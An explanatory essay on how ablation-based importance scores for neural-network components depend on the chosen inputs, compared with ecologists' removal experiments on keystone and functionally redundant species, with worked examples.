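# Does the importance of a neural network's components depend on its inputs? Lessons from ecology for pruning, monitoring and safety claims

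## What does it mean to say that part of a network is important?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many layers of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Nobody decides in advance what a given part of the network will do, so researchers have to find out afterwards. An engineer who knows which parts matter least can prune the network, deleting those parts so that it costs less to run. A safety researcher may want to know which parts make a chatbot refuse a dangerous request, and whether monitoring them would give warning of trouble.

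Researchers usually test how important a part of a network is by removing it and measuring how much performance drops. Ecologists do the same with species, and they have found that a species can matter a great deal in one place and very little in another. A network's inputs are comparable to a species' habitat, since the drop in performance is always measured on a particular set of inputs. If a different set would have given a different result, then a claim that the part is important is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

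### Heads, neurons, layers and circuits

Many of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list begins the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026) describe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* as a communication channel that all the later parts share. Each part reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in.

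An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the head computes how much weight to give the other tokens available to it, and copies information from the ones with the most weight. Heads often specialise. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes heads in the language model BERT that link verbs to their direct objects, and others that link nouns to their determiners. It also describes induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B a more likely continuation.

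MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention heads and work on each position separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as doing more abstract processing and as hard to interpret, because the model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. A neuron, or unit, is a single number inside such a layer that changes with the input. In networks that process images, "unit" often means a whole feature map, a grid of numbers showing where a pattern occurs in the image.

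A component is any part of a network that a researcher can remove on its own. It may be a neuron, a head, a layer or a single weight, and the choice greatly affects how many components there are to study. Each of the five models in Li and Subramani's study has between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one of the model's behaviours. The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. When the model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary hands an apple to somebody, it fills in "John". Researchers have traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification, to a group of heads that includes "Name Movers", which raise the score of the right name, and "S-Inhibition"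 heads, which influence the Name Movers.

### Removing a component

To ablate a component is to run the network with that component's output replaced by a stand-in value. For one attention head the procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a set of test inputs and a measure of success. The commonest measure is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer.
2. Run the intact model on the inputs and record the loss.
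3. Run it again, but at the point where the head would add its output to the stream, insert the stand-in value. Everything downstream then computes as usual from the altered stream.
4. Subtract the intact model's loss from the new loss, and average over the inputs.
5. Put the head back and go on to the next one.

The third step is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports that an existing ablation program zeroed a slice of numbers after the model had already mixed the outputs of all the heads in the layer, so it removed a little of every head instead of the whole of one. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, scores from the faulty code had almost no correlation with scores from a corrected version (0.057), and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common.

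Researchers use several stand-in values:

- Zero ablation inserts zeros.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- Resampling ablation inserts the component's output on another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation, a proposal of Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, inserts whichever constant does the least harm on average.

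These can give very different numbers for the same component, and some of the difference is damage from the stand-in value itself.

Activation patching is similar to ablation but more targeted, because it replaces a component's output with its output on a second, deliberately chosen input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a component's output is saved while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserted into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the component carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

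A gradient score estimates the effect of such a replacement without performing it, by multiplying the change in the component's output by the slope of the loss at that point. This saves time when there are many components to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one would take a separate run, but two forward passes and one backward pass give gradient scores for all of them on one pair of prompts. The estimate is reliable only near the point where the slope was taken, and Li and Janson warn that it can misjudge a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear model.

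### The score and its inputs

An importance score is a number for how much a component matters. For ablation it has a simple definition:

> I(c; D) = average over inputs x from D of [loss with c ablated − loss of the intact model]

Here c is the component and D is the input distribution, meaning the population of inputs, with their frequencies, on which importance is measured. A high score means that removing the component does a lot of harm. A negative score means that the model does better without it, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses attention heads like this. Because the score is an average, a head that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half scores zero. Kramár and colleagues guard against this cancellation in their gradient estimates by taking absolute values before averaging.

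Existing definitions of importance already include D. Li and Janson measure importance on a "subtask", a population of inputs that a person assembled to capture one aspect of the model's behaviour. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a component's score for one input at a time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines a component as important for an input if ablating it makes the model worse on that input; the damage should extend to similar inputs if the network's internal mechanisms generalise. Heimersheim and Nanda hold that patching results do not describe behaviour outside the prompts used. Still, it is easy to leave out D when shortening a result to "this head matters".

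The choice of inputs affects the score in three ways, of which the test inputs are only the most visible.

The choice of inputs also affects the value that replaces a component's output, unless that value is zero. A mean, a resampled output or an optimal constant has to come from some set of examples. *Successor Heads* (2023) defines mean ablation by the average output "over a chosen distribution", and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, adds that this reference set should ideally match the test prompts in token position and template. A researcher who moves to new inputs and recomputes the mean therefore changes both the inputs and the replacement value.

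How important a component appears also depends on how success is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a particular wrong one, such as "Mary" against "John". This measure makes sense only on prompts where those two names are the main candidates, and by design it doesn't detect a component that raises both scores equally. Other measures apply to any prompt but can change more on some inputs than on others. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answer. The log-probability of the correct answer still changed in both cases. Probability has a similar problem to accuracy because, according to Heimersheim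 and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to an answer's raw score may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The definition also assumes that the rest of the network is unchanged. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, it might not do so after a change to some earlier head. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching one place at a time generally cannot determine whether it would. They then tested one connection directly, in the circuit that picks out "John". In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of a Name Mover head by only 2.62% of that effect's typical size. This is reassuring for this pair of heads, although they call the result exploratory.

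### A worked example

Take an imaginary head that matters mostly for computer code. On 99.9% of inputs, which are ordinary prose, ablating it raises the loss by 0.001. On the remaining 0.1%, which are code, ablating it raises the loss by 2.0. Its score is

> 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 2.0 ≈ 0.003

This score is small, so anyone pruning the model by such scores might well cut the head. Two thirds of the score comes from the one input in a thousand that contains code. Nine times out of ten, a random sample of 100 inputs would contain no code and give a score of 0.001.

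Now suppose that programmers take up the model and code rises to 20% of its inputs. The score becomes

> 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 2.0 ≈ 0.4

The head's importance has gone up more than 130-fold, even though the network's weights are the same and the head computes exactly what it did before on any given input. The cause is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which the network was trained or measured and the inputs it receives later. Inputs from the same population as the original ones are in-distribution, and inputs from a different population are out-of-distribution. In this example, the shift is only a change in how often each kind of input occurs.

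In general, if a share p of the inputs is of type B and the rest are of type A, then

> I(c; D) = (1 − p) × I(c; A) + p × I(c; B)

Anyone who knows the score for each of the two input types can calculate the score for any mixture of them without rerunning the model, provided the inputs within each type stay the same.

This identity holds only if the replacement value is fixed. Suppose the head's output is 0 on prose and 10 on code, and the experimenter uses mean ablation. With 0.1% code, the mean is 0.01, so ablation hardly changes anything on prose. With 20% code, the mean is 2. Ablation now replaces a 0 with a 2 on every prose input, so its effect on prose need not stay at 0.001. Part of any change in the score would then come from the change in the replacement value. Zero ablation avoids this problem, as does computing the mean once and reusing it.

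### Two studies of deleted neurons

A case similar to this example caused a disagreement in 2018. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted units from image classifiers by setting them to zero, partly to test whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than the rest. Such selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Its correlation with importance was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network for small photographs from CIFAR-10. Morcos and Barrett (2018) explained to a general audience, in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and the team left other cases to future research.

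Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet, an image network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

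The test set had the same number of photographs in every class, and the stand-in was always zero, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about 0.1 points, roughly half of the overall drop. On a test set of only bedrooms, replacing the same unit's output with zero would cause a 15-point drop.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that removing selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But they also found that a unit's selectivity predicted the largest drop in accuracy that its removal caused in any single class. The two teams' conclusions are compatible, because a large drop in one class may have little effect on the average over all the classes.

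It follows from arithmetic that a component's importance score can vary with the inputs if removing the component hurts performance more on some inputs than on others. But the head in the worked example was invented, with numbers chosen to make the effect large, and a bed detector tested on bedrooms is a fairly easy case. The open questions are how much scores vary in real networks when the inputs change in realistic ways, why they vary, and whether anyone could predict the change.

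## What did ecologists find when they removed species?

Ecologists' most famous removal experiment took starfish off a rocky shore. Ecologists have since repeated it on many other stretches of coast, so they can say how much one species' importance varies from place to place, and partly why.

### Paine's starfish

In June 1963 Robert Paine, a zoologist at the University of Washington, began keeping a stretch of shore at Mukkaw Bay free of the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus*, which eats mussels, barnacles and other shellfish. The stretch was about eight metres long and two metres from top to bottom. He left the starfish alone on the shore beside it for comparison.

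After the removal, barnacles settled first, and by September they had taken 60 to 80% of the space (Paine, 1966, *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*). By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the seaweeds were disappearing for lack of room, and the chitons and larger limpets, which graze on the rock, had moved away. The number of species fell from 15 to 8, while the neighbouring shore looked the same as before.

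Space on the rock is scarce there, and mussels compete for it best. A starfish can remove 20 to 60 barnacles at once, leaving bare patches where weaker competitors can settle. Removing the starfish therefore harmed species it never eats. A sponge and the sea slug that feeds on it were displaced, and anemones became sparser. Paine had recorded 1,049 items of the starfish's food, but nobody could have learned from its diet that the sponge depended on the starfish.

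The area had another predator, a small whelk. Without the starfish, the whelk's density rose 10- to 20-fold, which probably slowed the mussels' spread but did not visibly help diversity.

In 1969 Paine called such species keystones, after the stone that holds an arch together. His evidence at that point was thin. *The keystone species concept* (Cottee-Jones and Whittaker, 2012) notes that he had a single plot, no replicates, and no neighbouring plots from which he had removed a different species. Paine later described the 1966 paper as "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant professor". But he repeated the removal on Tatoosh Island, also in Washington, and mussels again took over, this time along 40 metres of coast, according to Scientific American's *The Man Whose Dynasty Changed Ecology*.

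### A formula for a species' importance

Paine's two counts give the size of the change but don't take into account how common the starfish was. A forest would obviously change if somebody removed all its trees. Ecologists wanted to pick out species that have a large effect despite being scarce. Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, therefore defined a keystone species as one whose effect is large, and also disproportionately large relative to its abundance. They proposed a measure called community importance:

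> CI = [(tN − tD) / tN] × (1 / p)

Here t is a measurable trait of the community, such as the number of species or the amount of plant growth. Its value is tN in the intact community and tD after the species is removed. The species' abundance before removal is p, usually measured as its total weight divided by the combined weight of all the other species. A species whose effect is exactly proportional to its abundance scores 1, or −1 if the trait rises when the species is removed. A keystone species scores far above 1 or far below −1.

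With Paine's counts, tN is 15 and tD is 8, so the community lost 7/15 of its species, or about 0.47. Suppose that the starfish weighed 2% as much as everything else on the rock (an invented figure). Then

> CI = 0.47 × (1 / 0.02) ≈ 23

A seaweed that weighed half as much as everything else, and whose removal eliminated the same seven species, would score only 0.93. It would matter just as much to the community as a whole, but ecologists would call it a dominant species instead of a keystone.

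Dividing by p can produce misleadingly high scores when p is very small. A virus that made wildebeest sneeze would weigh almost nothing, so even a trivial effect might give it an enormous score. Power and colleagues use this example to explain why a keystone must also have a large total effect, measured before dividing by abundance. When p is small, a small error in measuring it can also change the score greatly. If the starfish's true share were 1% instead of 2%, its score would double.

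The ablation score for a network component is closest to the difference tN − tD. Both measures require somebody to choose what to count, and for the starfish this choice can reverse the result. Paine counted the larger species living on the rock itself. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, add the species that live on, between and underneath the mussels. On Tatoosh Island the shore with starfish has about 45 species when the count includes those attached to other organisms. Where the starfish are gone and a thick mussel bed has formed, there are more than 300. With the same invented 2%, community importance becomes

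> CI = [(45 − 300) / 45] × (1 / 0.02) ≈ −283

So the starfish greatly increases diversity by one count and greatly reduces it by the other. Both counts are legitimate, but Lafferty and Suchanek found that only 1% of the papers citing the experiment mention that Paine was counting the species that occupy bare rock.

### The same starfish on other shores

The formula has no term for where the ecologist measured t. Paine worked on headlands exposed to waves, and *The Keystone Species Concept* (Menge, 1994) reports experiments that tested whether the starfish matters as much elsewhere.

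He and his colleagues chose two sites on the Oregon coast, Boiler Bay and Strawberry Hill, which are tens of kilometres apart. Each has a location exposed to waves and a sheltered one a few hundred metres away. In 1990 and 1991 the team transplanted clumps of 50 mussels to large plots low on the shore, some with starfish and some without, and recorded how long the mussels survived. They also marked out patches of rock to see which animals would recolonise them. They measured the arrival and growth of young mussels every month for four years to learn how quickly new prey appeared.

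All the transplanted mussels died within two weeks at the exposed location at Strawberry Hill, but this took more than 52 weeks at the sheltered location at Boiler Bay. Mussels took over the plots without starfish at exposed Strawberry Hill within nine months, but after 14 months whelks, which had become larger and more numerous, stopped their advance. Mussels did not take over such plots at the other three locations, apparently because few young mussels arrived there. Over a longer period, starfish kept large adult mussels off the lower shore at the exposed locations of both sites, but not at the sheltered ones.

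Menge distinguishes three regimes:

- On exposed headlands, starfish do most of the killing and the effect is strong. This is keystone predation as Paine described it.
- In a sheltered cove, the effect is weaker, and starfish share it with whelks and possibly other predators. Menge calls this diffuse predation.
- At a sheltered location that sand regularly buries, predation of any kind matters little.

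The contrast arose partly because starfish were larger and more abundant at Strawberry Hill, but the supply of prey also matters. A predator that stops its prey from taking over is important only where the prey would otherwise do so. On a shore where few young mussels settle, removing the starfish changes little.

Menge, Blanchette and colleagues (2004), in *Species Interaction Strength*, later compared plots with and without starfish at 14 sites along 1,300 km of the American west coast. They kept to fairly exposed headlands to limit the influence of waves. The total effect of the starfish varied most between sites within the same region. The effect per starfish did not differ between regions, and the total tended to be high where starfish were dense. On that scale, much of the variation in the species' importance came from how many starfish there were.

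More recently, Menge, Gravem and colleagues (2023) had some success in predicting where predators matter. For *A unified meta-ecosystem dynamics model*, they excluded predators, grazers or both at ten sites in Oregon and New Zealand for 26 to 29 months. They expected the effect of predators to depend on upwelling, the rise of cold, nutrient-rich water from below. When upwelling is intermittent, nutrients reach the surface and the resulting plankton stays close to shore, where it feeds mussels and barnacles. Constant upwelling sweeps the plankton out to sea, and constant downwelling brings in water with few nutrients. As they had predicted, predators had the greatest effect where upwelling was intermittent. Ecologists had paid attention to one starfish for decades, but grazers explained more of the variation in these communities than predators did, especially in New Zealand.

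### Whelks without starfish

A species' importance can depend on which other species are present, as well as on conditions such as waves and plankton. Navarrete and Menge (1996), in *Keystone Predation and Interaction Strength*, removed starfish from some areas of the Oregon shore, whelks from others and both from a third group, and left a fourth group undisturbed. They ran each combination four times in exposed and sheltered habitats at two sites, and recorded the survival of transplanted mussels in every area.

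Removing the whelks made an important difference to the mussels only where starfish were absent. An ecologist who removed one species at a time from the intact shore would therefore have concluded, correctly for that shore, that whelks hardly matter. They matter less there partly because starfish keep them scarce. Whelk numbers began to recover less than four months after the starfish removals started, and whelk sizes after about six months.

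The whelks compensated for only part of the loss. The starfish population had 2 to 10 times the effect of the whelk population, and a single starfish had hundreds or thousands of times the effect of a single whelk. Even so, Navarrete and Menge want ecologists to stop calling weak predators "redundant", because a species that does little now may take on a major role after another species disappears. Ecologists have built the broader insurance hypothesis on that possibility. It holds that having many species protects an ecosystem against change.

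Navarrete and Menge found that starfish preyed heavily on the transplanted mussels in all the habitats they tested, including sheltered ones, where the earlier Oregon experiments had found slow or weak predation. This doesn't fit the simple explanation based on waves, although the effect of an individual starfish did vary between sites and levels of wave exposure. The results may also differ because Navarrete and Menge transplanted only one of the two local mussel species, *Mytilus trossulus*. Placing mussels within a starfish's reach shows how readily it eats them, but doesn't show whether the rest of the community depends on that predation. There is better evidence that this dependence differs between exposed and sheltered shores.

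Removing species in every possible combination would be safest, but the number of combinations doubles with each added species. The 15 species in Paine's count would require 32,768 plots, one for each combination. Power and colleagues call the number prohibitive in most cases and recommend combining a few removals with statistical models of the rest.

### Floods, fruit bats and a ten-year wait

The same is true of species other than starfish. Power and colleagues list about twenty cases in which a species, or a group of similar species, has a keystone effect under some conditions and a weaker effect or none under others. Five of these cases appear below.

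| Species | Keystone effect | Weak effect or none | Suspected reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory snail *Nucella lapillus*, New England | Calm water | Rough water | Force of the waves |
| Predatory snail *Concholepas concholepas*, Chile | Rough water | Calm water, or where sea squirts dominate | Force of the waves; how vulnerable the prey is |
| Two insect-eating fish, California rivers | After winter floods | Drought years | Winter survival of prey that resists predators |
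| Flying foxes (large fruit bats), South Pacific | Islands that have lost their large fruit-eating birds | Probably islands that still have them | Other animals that spread seeds |
| Elephants, African savannah | Sparse or burnt woodland | Dense, undisturbed woodland | Size of the trees |

The two snails live on rocky shores and eat similar prey, but rough water weakens the effect of one, while the other has a strong effect where the water is rough. Knowing that waves matter is therefore not enough to predict whether they will make a new species more or less important.

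In the rivers, conditions change from year to year in the same place. The fish are the top predators. They eat invertebrates and young fish, and the effects pass down the food chain to control how much algae grows. A winter flood kills many of the grazers that predators can't easily eat. After a drought winter, more of these grazers survive, and they presumably eat algae whether or not the fish are there. A removal experiment done in a drought year would have missed the fish's effect on algae.

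The flying foxes resemble the whelks, except that people removed the other species. On the island of Mangaia, after every fruit-eating and nectar-feeding bird had died out, one species of flying fox was the last flying animal able to carry large seeds. On Guam, hunting had nearly eliminated the flying foxes too, and researchers sampling there found no seeds dispersed by birds or mammals. They found many on Samoa, where flying foxes are still abundant. Power and colleagues suggest that as species are lost, more of the survivors may become keystone species. They also give the opposing argument that very heavy losses may destroy the structure that gave any species such a role.

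The measured importance of a species also depends on how long the experiment runs. In the desert of the American Southwest, James Brown and Edward Heske kept kangaroo rats, which eat seeds, out of experimental plots. Power and colleagues report that the strong effects took more than ten years to appear, by which time the funding had ended. The vegetation had changed drastically from shrubland towards grassland, and the other rodents had changed with it. After only five years, ecologists would have concluded that kangaroo rats had little importance. Even the ten-year result may apply only near the boundary between the two types of vegetation. Because the plots excluded several species of kangaroo rat together, the experiment could not show whether any one of them was a keystone species.

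### The dispute over the word "keystone"

By the early 1990s ecologists were applying the word "keystone" to so many kinds of species that some wanted to abandon it. *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation* (Mills, Soule and Doak, 1993) sorted the uses into five types: predators, prey, plants that feed many animals, animals that pollinate or spread seeds, and species such as beavers that alter the habitat. Ecologists could not even tell from the label whether removing a species would raise or lower the number of species in its community. Removing a "keystone prey" species would raise it in one theoretical model and lower it in a modified version.

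Mills and colleagues' more serious objection was that the term "keystone species" suggests a fixed property of a species, "when in actuality the keystone role is particular to a defined environmental setting". They also warned that removing several ordinary species together might do as much damage as removing a keystone. They proposed dropping the label and measuring the strength of interactions instead. At the time, they knew of one study that had measured this for a whole set of species, in which Paine tested seven grazers on young brown algae and found that only two had a strong effect. That could mean strong effects are exceptional or, as Mills and colleagues note, that 29% of species have them.

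Power and colleagues, including Paine, Menge and Mills himself, replied in a paper that followed a meeting in Hawaii in December 1994. They meant community importance (CI) to replace intuition with a number that ecologists could measure. They also accepted that a species' importance depends on its setting, and devoted their long table of cases to this point. But they called numerical thresholds premature, so a species with a CI of 23 might or might not qualify as a keystone.

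In 2012, after more than 1,600 articles had used the term "keystone", Cottee-Jones and Whittaker found that it still had no threshold. They add that measuring p properly means counting or weighing the whole community, and that most species make up such a small share of it that nearly every top predator could qualify as a keystone. They would accept a much looser definition, a species "of demonstrable importance for ecosystem function", and suspect that the word may be most valuable as a metaphor.

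*From Diversity to Disruption* (Shukla 2023), a master's thesis and the most recent survey, suggests that few ecologists ever adopted the measurements. It collected 157 studies that together call 230 animal species keystones. For 107 of these species, researchers assigned the label retrospectively, by assessing two or more earlier studies. Very few studies report the data that a quantitative definition requires, and Shukla concludes that keystone status should not be a yes-or-no matter. Community importance does answer the criticism that "keystone" is vague when it is calculated for a stated trait in a stated place. But it can't justify calling a species a keystone everywhere it lives, and its inventors did not claim that it could.

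Ecologists have so far had little success recognising important species from their traits. If they could, they would not need to repeat the removal experiment in each new place. Menge's 1994 paper surveyed 17 examples and found that none of 11 previously proposed differences separated keystone predation from diffuse predation, though the rate at which prey arrives and grows might. Shukla compared how much communities changed when a keystone species declined or disappeared. Her best statistical model explained about 9% of the variation, using the species' body mass, role and position in the food chain, along with the type of human disturbance.

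By contrast, Menge, Gravem and colleagues cite earlier work in which ocean conditions explained up to about half of the variance in predation and competition on the coasts they study. This figure and Shukla's are not directly comparable, because Shukla pooled very different ecosystems and outcomes, while the ocean figure is an upper limit from a few well-studied shores. In 1996, Power and colleagues doubted that a field guide to important species could be based on traits alone, and said it would need range maps showing how each species' effect varies with conditions.

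## Why can a species that seems redundant matter when conditions change?

Whelks on the Oregon shore had little effect on the mussels until the starfish were gone. A change in the weather can also make a species more important, even if all its neighbours stay. Ecologists call species functionally redundant when they do the same job under the conditions examined, so that losing one has little effect. The insurance hypothesis depends on such species responding differently to change, so that some do well in conditions that harm the others.

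### Two grasses

In a hypothetical meadow, half the years are wet and half are dry. Grass A yields 10 units of plant matter in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while grass B yields 3 and 8. When they grow together, whichever does better that year crowds out the other.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| B alone | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Both, better performer dominates | 10 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
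| Both, always in equal shares | 6.5 | 5 | 5.75 | 0.56 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a low variance means a steady yield. Adding B to a meadow of A raises the mean from 6 to 9 and cuts the variance from 16 to 1.

Removing B from the mixed meadow causes no loss in a wet year and a loss of 6 units in a dry one. B's average importance therefore depends on how often dry years occur. If half the years are dry, the average loss is 3 units a year. If one year in twenty is dry, the average loss is 0.3 units a year. In that climate, an ecologist who ran a three-year removal experiment would have an 86% chance of seeing no dry year.

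Such an experiment would also fail to distinguish B from a third grass, C, that yields 3 in wet years and 1 in dry ones, because both seem equally useless in wet years. Removing C would not reduce yield in either kind of year, but learning this requires observing a drought or knowing how each grass grows in one.

### From two species to many

Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, turned the insurance hypothesis from an intuition into a mathematical model. They imagine drawing n species at random from a pool. The productivity of each species varies randomly over time between 0 and 1, and one of two rules gives the productivity of the whole ecosystem:

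> Dominance: total = the highest productivity of any species at that time
>
> Equivalence: total = the average productivity of all the species at that time

They then calculate the mean and variance of the total over time. They expect real ecosystems to lie between the two rules, and note that in competition experiments a mixture of two plants often yields about as much as the more productive one grown alone.

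Under dominance, adding species lowers the variance (the buffering effect) and raises the mean (the performance-enhancing effect). If the species fluctuate independently and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, as in the paper's simulations, the mean is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of species. One species has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.083, while ten species have a mean of 0.91 and a variance of 0.007.

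Under equivalence, ten such species have a variance of 0.008, nearly as low, but the mean stays at 0.5 however many species there are. Buffering only requires species that fluctuate out of step. Raising the mean also requires something that gives more weight to whichever species is doing well, as competition can. As the last row of the table shows, with equal shares the meadow is very steady but yields slightly less than A would alone.

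Yachi and Loreau call an ecosystem redundant once adding species no longer improves it. Fewer species are needed to reach that point when each one fluctuates widely. In the extreme case, every species is equally likely to be at full productivity or at zero, and ten species are enough for at least one to be at full productivity 99.9% of the time. If a community of 100 such species lost them one by one, its average productivity would barely change for the first 90 losses. It would be 97% of full productivity with five species left, 75% with two and 50% with one. They suggest that temperate ecosystems may decline suddenly like this, whereas some tropical ones, whose species may be steadier, would decline gradually.

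The model covers species at a single level of the food chain, such as plants competing for the same resource. It leaves out predators like the starfish, whose importance came from their effect on other species.

### When insurance fails

If all the species respond identically, any number of them behaves like one. In the model, this happens when their responses are perfectly correlated, because Yachi and Loreau also assume that every species has the same range. Without that assumption, species that rise and fall together can still insure each other. A grass that yields 6 in wet years and 4 in dry ones does best in the same years as A, yet adding it to a meadow of A gains 2 units in every dry year. Under dominance, the insurance effect on mean yield depends on whether the best performer changes. Grass C is never the best, and Yachi and Loreau point out that species with consistently low productivity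 add no insurance, however many of them there are.

The better performer must also take over before conditions change again. Suppose that wet and dry years alternate, and the dominant grass is always the one that did best the year before. A dominates in dry years and yields 2, while B dominates in wet years and yields 3. The mean yield is 2.5, lower than that of either grass alone. If wet and dry spells lasted for decades, this one-year delay would hardly matter.

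Isbell, Cowles and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying effects of biodiversity on ecosystem functioning across times and places*, describe this kind of failure in general terms as negative insurance, which occurs when the species that take over are less productive than those they replace. They also worked out how to measure insurance, by testing whether species are most dominant at the times and places where they grow best on their own. In an 18-year grassland experiment with fertilised and unfertilised plots, insurance had a fairly large positive effect, accounting for 19% of the extra growth from mixing species, and most of this was insurance across years.

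### Redundant for what?

In 2023 ecologists argued over whether to keep the term "functional redundancy". In *Reconsidering functional redundancy in biodiversity research*, Eisenhauer, Hines and colleagues (2023) call the term dangerous because "redundant" in everyday language describes something people can do without. They want to replace it with "functional similarity".

Eisenhauer and colleagues also doubt the evidence for redundancy. Most early experiments found that an ecosystem's functioning levels off as species are added, which suggests that the later species contribute little. But these experiments were mostly short and usually measured only one function, often plant growth. In grassland experiments that ran for more than four years, the benefit of extra species grew, and in some cases the levelling off almost disappeared. Theory also casts doubt on redundancy, since two species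 alike in every respect could not coexist for long before one displaced the other. Eisenhauer and colleagues adopt a question from earlier work, "redundancy for what?", and ask researchers always to name the function and the environmental conditions.

Fischer and de Bello (2023), in *On the uniqueness of functional redundancy*, defend the term "functional redundancy" by distinguishing effect traits, which determine what a species does to its ecosystem, from response traits, which determine how it copes with conditions. Species can have the same effect traits but different response traits. Ecologists call this variation response diversity.

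Fischer and de Bello compare three meadows in which some plants add nitrogen to the soil. The first has only one such species, which can't tolerate drought, so a drought ends the supply. The second has several, but the supply still ends because all are equally sensitive. In the third, at least one of several such species tolerates drought, so the supply continues. Before the drought, all three meadows have the same score on a standard measure of how much their species differ in their effects, so Fischer and de Bello argue that similarity alone is too imprecise a concept. They also interpret the long experiments differently. When one species declines and another with the same function takes its place, they regard this as redundancy. They point out that engineers value redundancy because it makes structures safer.

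In their *Reply* (2023), Eisenhauer, Hines and Rillig agree that ecologists should specify and measure similarities and differences between species separately. They still object to calling species redundant when important parts of their biology differ, and note that workers made redundant lose their jobs.

The two sides disagree much more about the word "redundancy" than about the biology. Both accept that species can do the same job now and react differently to a drought. Fischer and de Bello are right that similarity under present conditions doesn't show which meadow will keep its nitrogen. A count of redundant species doesn't show it either, unless someone has also measured how those species respond to drought. Microbiologists have begun to measure such responses. *The illusion of functional stability* (2026) combines the overlap in what microbes' genes enable them to do with differences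 in how their gene activity changes with the environment, and it treats redundancy and insurance as separate quantities. A review of bacteria exposed to antibiotics, *Functional redundancy as a stabilizing principle in bacterial communities under antibiotic perturbation* (2026), likewise treats protection as dependent on similar species differing in tolerance.

### A count of 147 grassland species

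Isbell, Calcagno and colleagues (2011) provide the largest body of evidence that different species matter under different conditions, in *High plant diversity is needed to maintain ecosystem services*. They combined 17 experiments in which researchers had sown grassland plots with different mixtures of 147 plant species. The experiments covered 557 contexts, each defined as one function, such as plant growth or nutrient uptake, measured in one year, at one place and under one scenario of environmental change, such as extra carbon dioxide or grazing.

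For each context, the researchers began with a statistical model that predicted the function from the presence or absence of every species. They then dropped species one at a time as long as this improved the model's AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra variable. A species "promoted" the function if it remained in the final model and its effect was in the desirable direction. About 27% of the species promoted the function in any one context, and 84% did so in at least one.

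The second figure, 84%, is weak evidence that nearly every species matters somewhere, because a count of species that helped at least once can only rise as researchers add contexts. Isbell and colleagues treat the rise as a finding. They plotted how many species had helped at least once in random sets of contexts of increasing size, but they did not estimate how many would have been counted by chance. In a large sample, AIC keeps a variable with no real effect roughly 16% of the time. Half of those effects would point in the desirable direction, so about 8% of species with no effect would seem to help in a given context. The observed 27% is well above that, so most of the species selected in a given context probably do help there. But with an average of 33 contexts per experiment, a species with no effect would have many chances to be selected as helpful at least once.

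The grass *Pascopyrum smithii* promoted a function in only 2% of its contexts, but in one of these it increased soil carbon more than any other species in the experiment. It may be a rare specialist, like grass B in a wet climate, although a 2% success rate is no higher than chance would produce.

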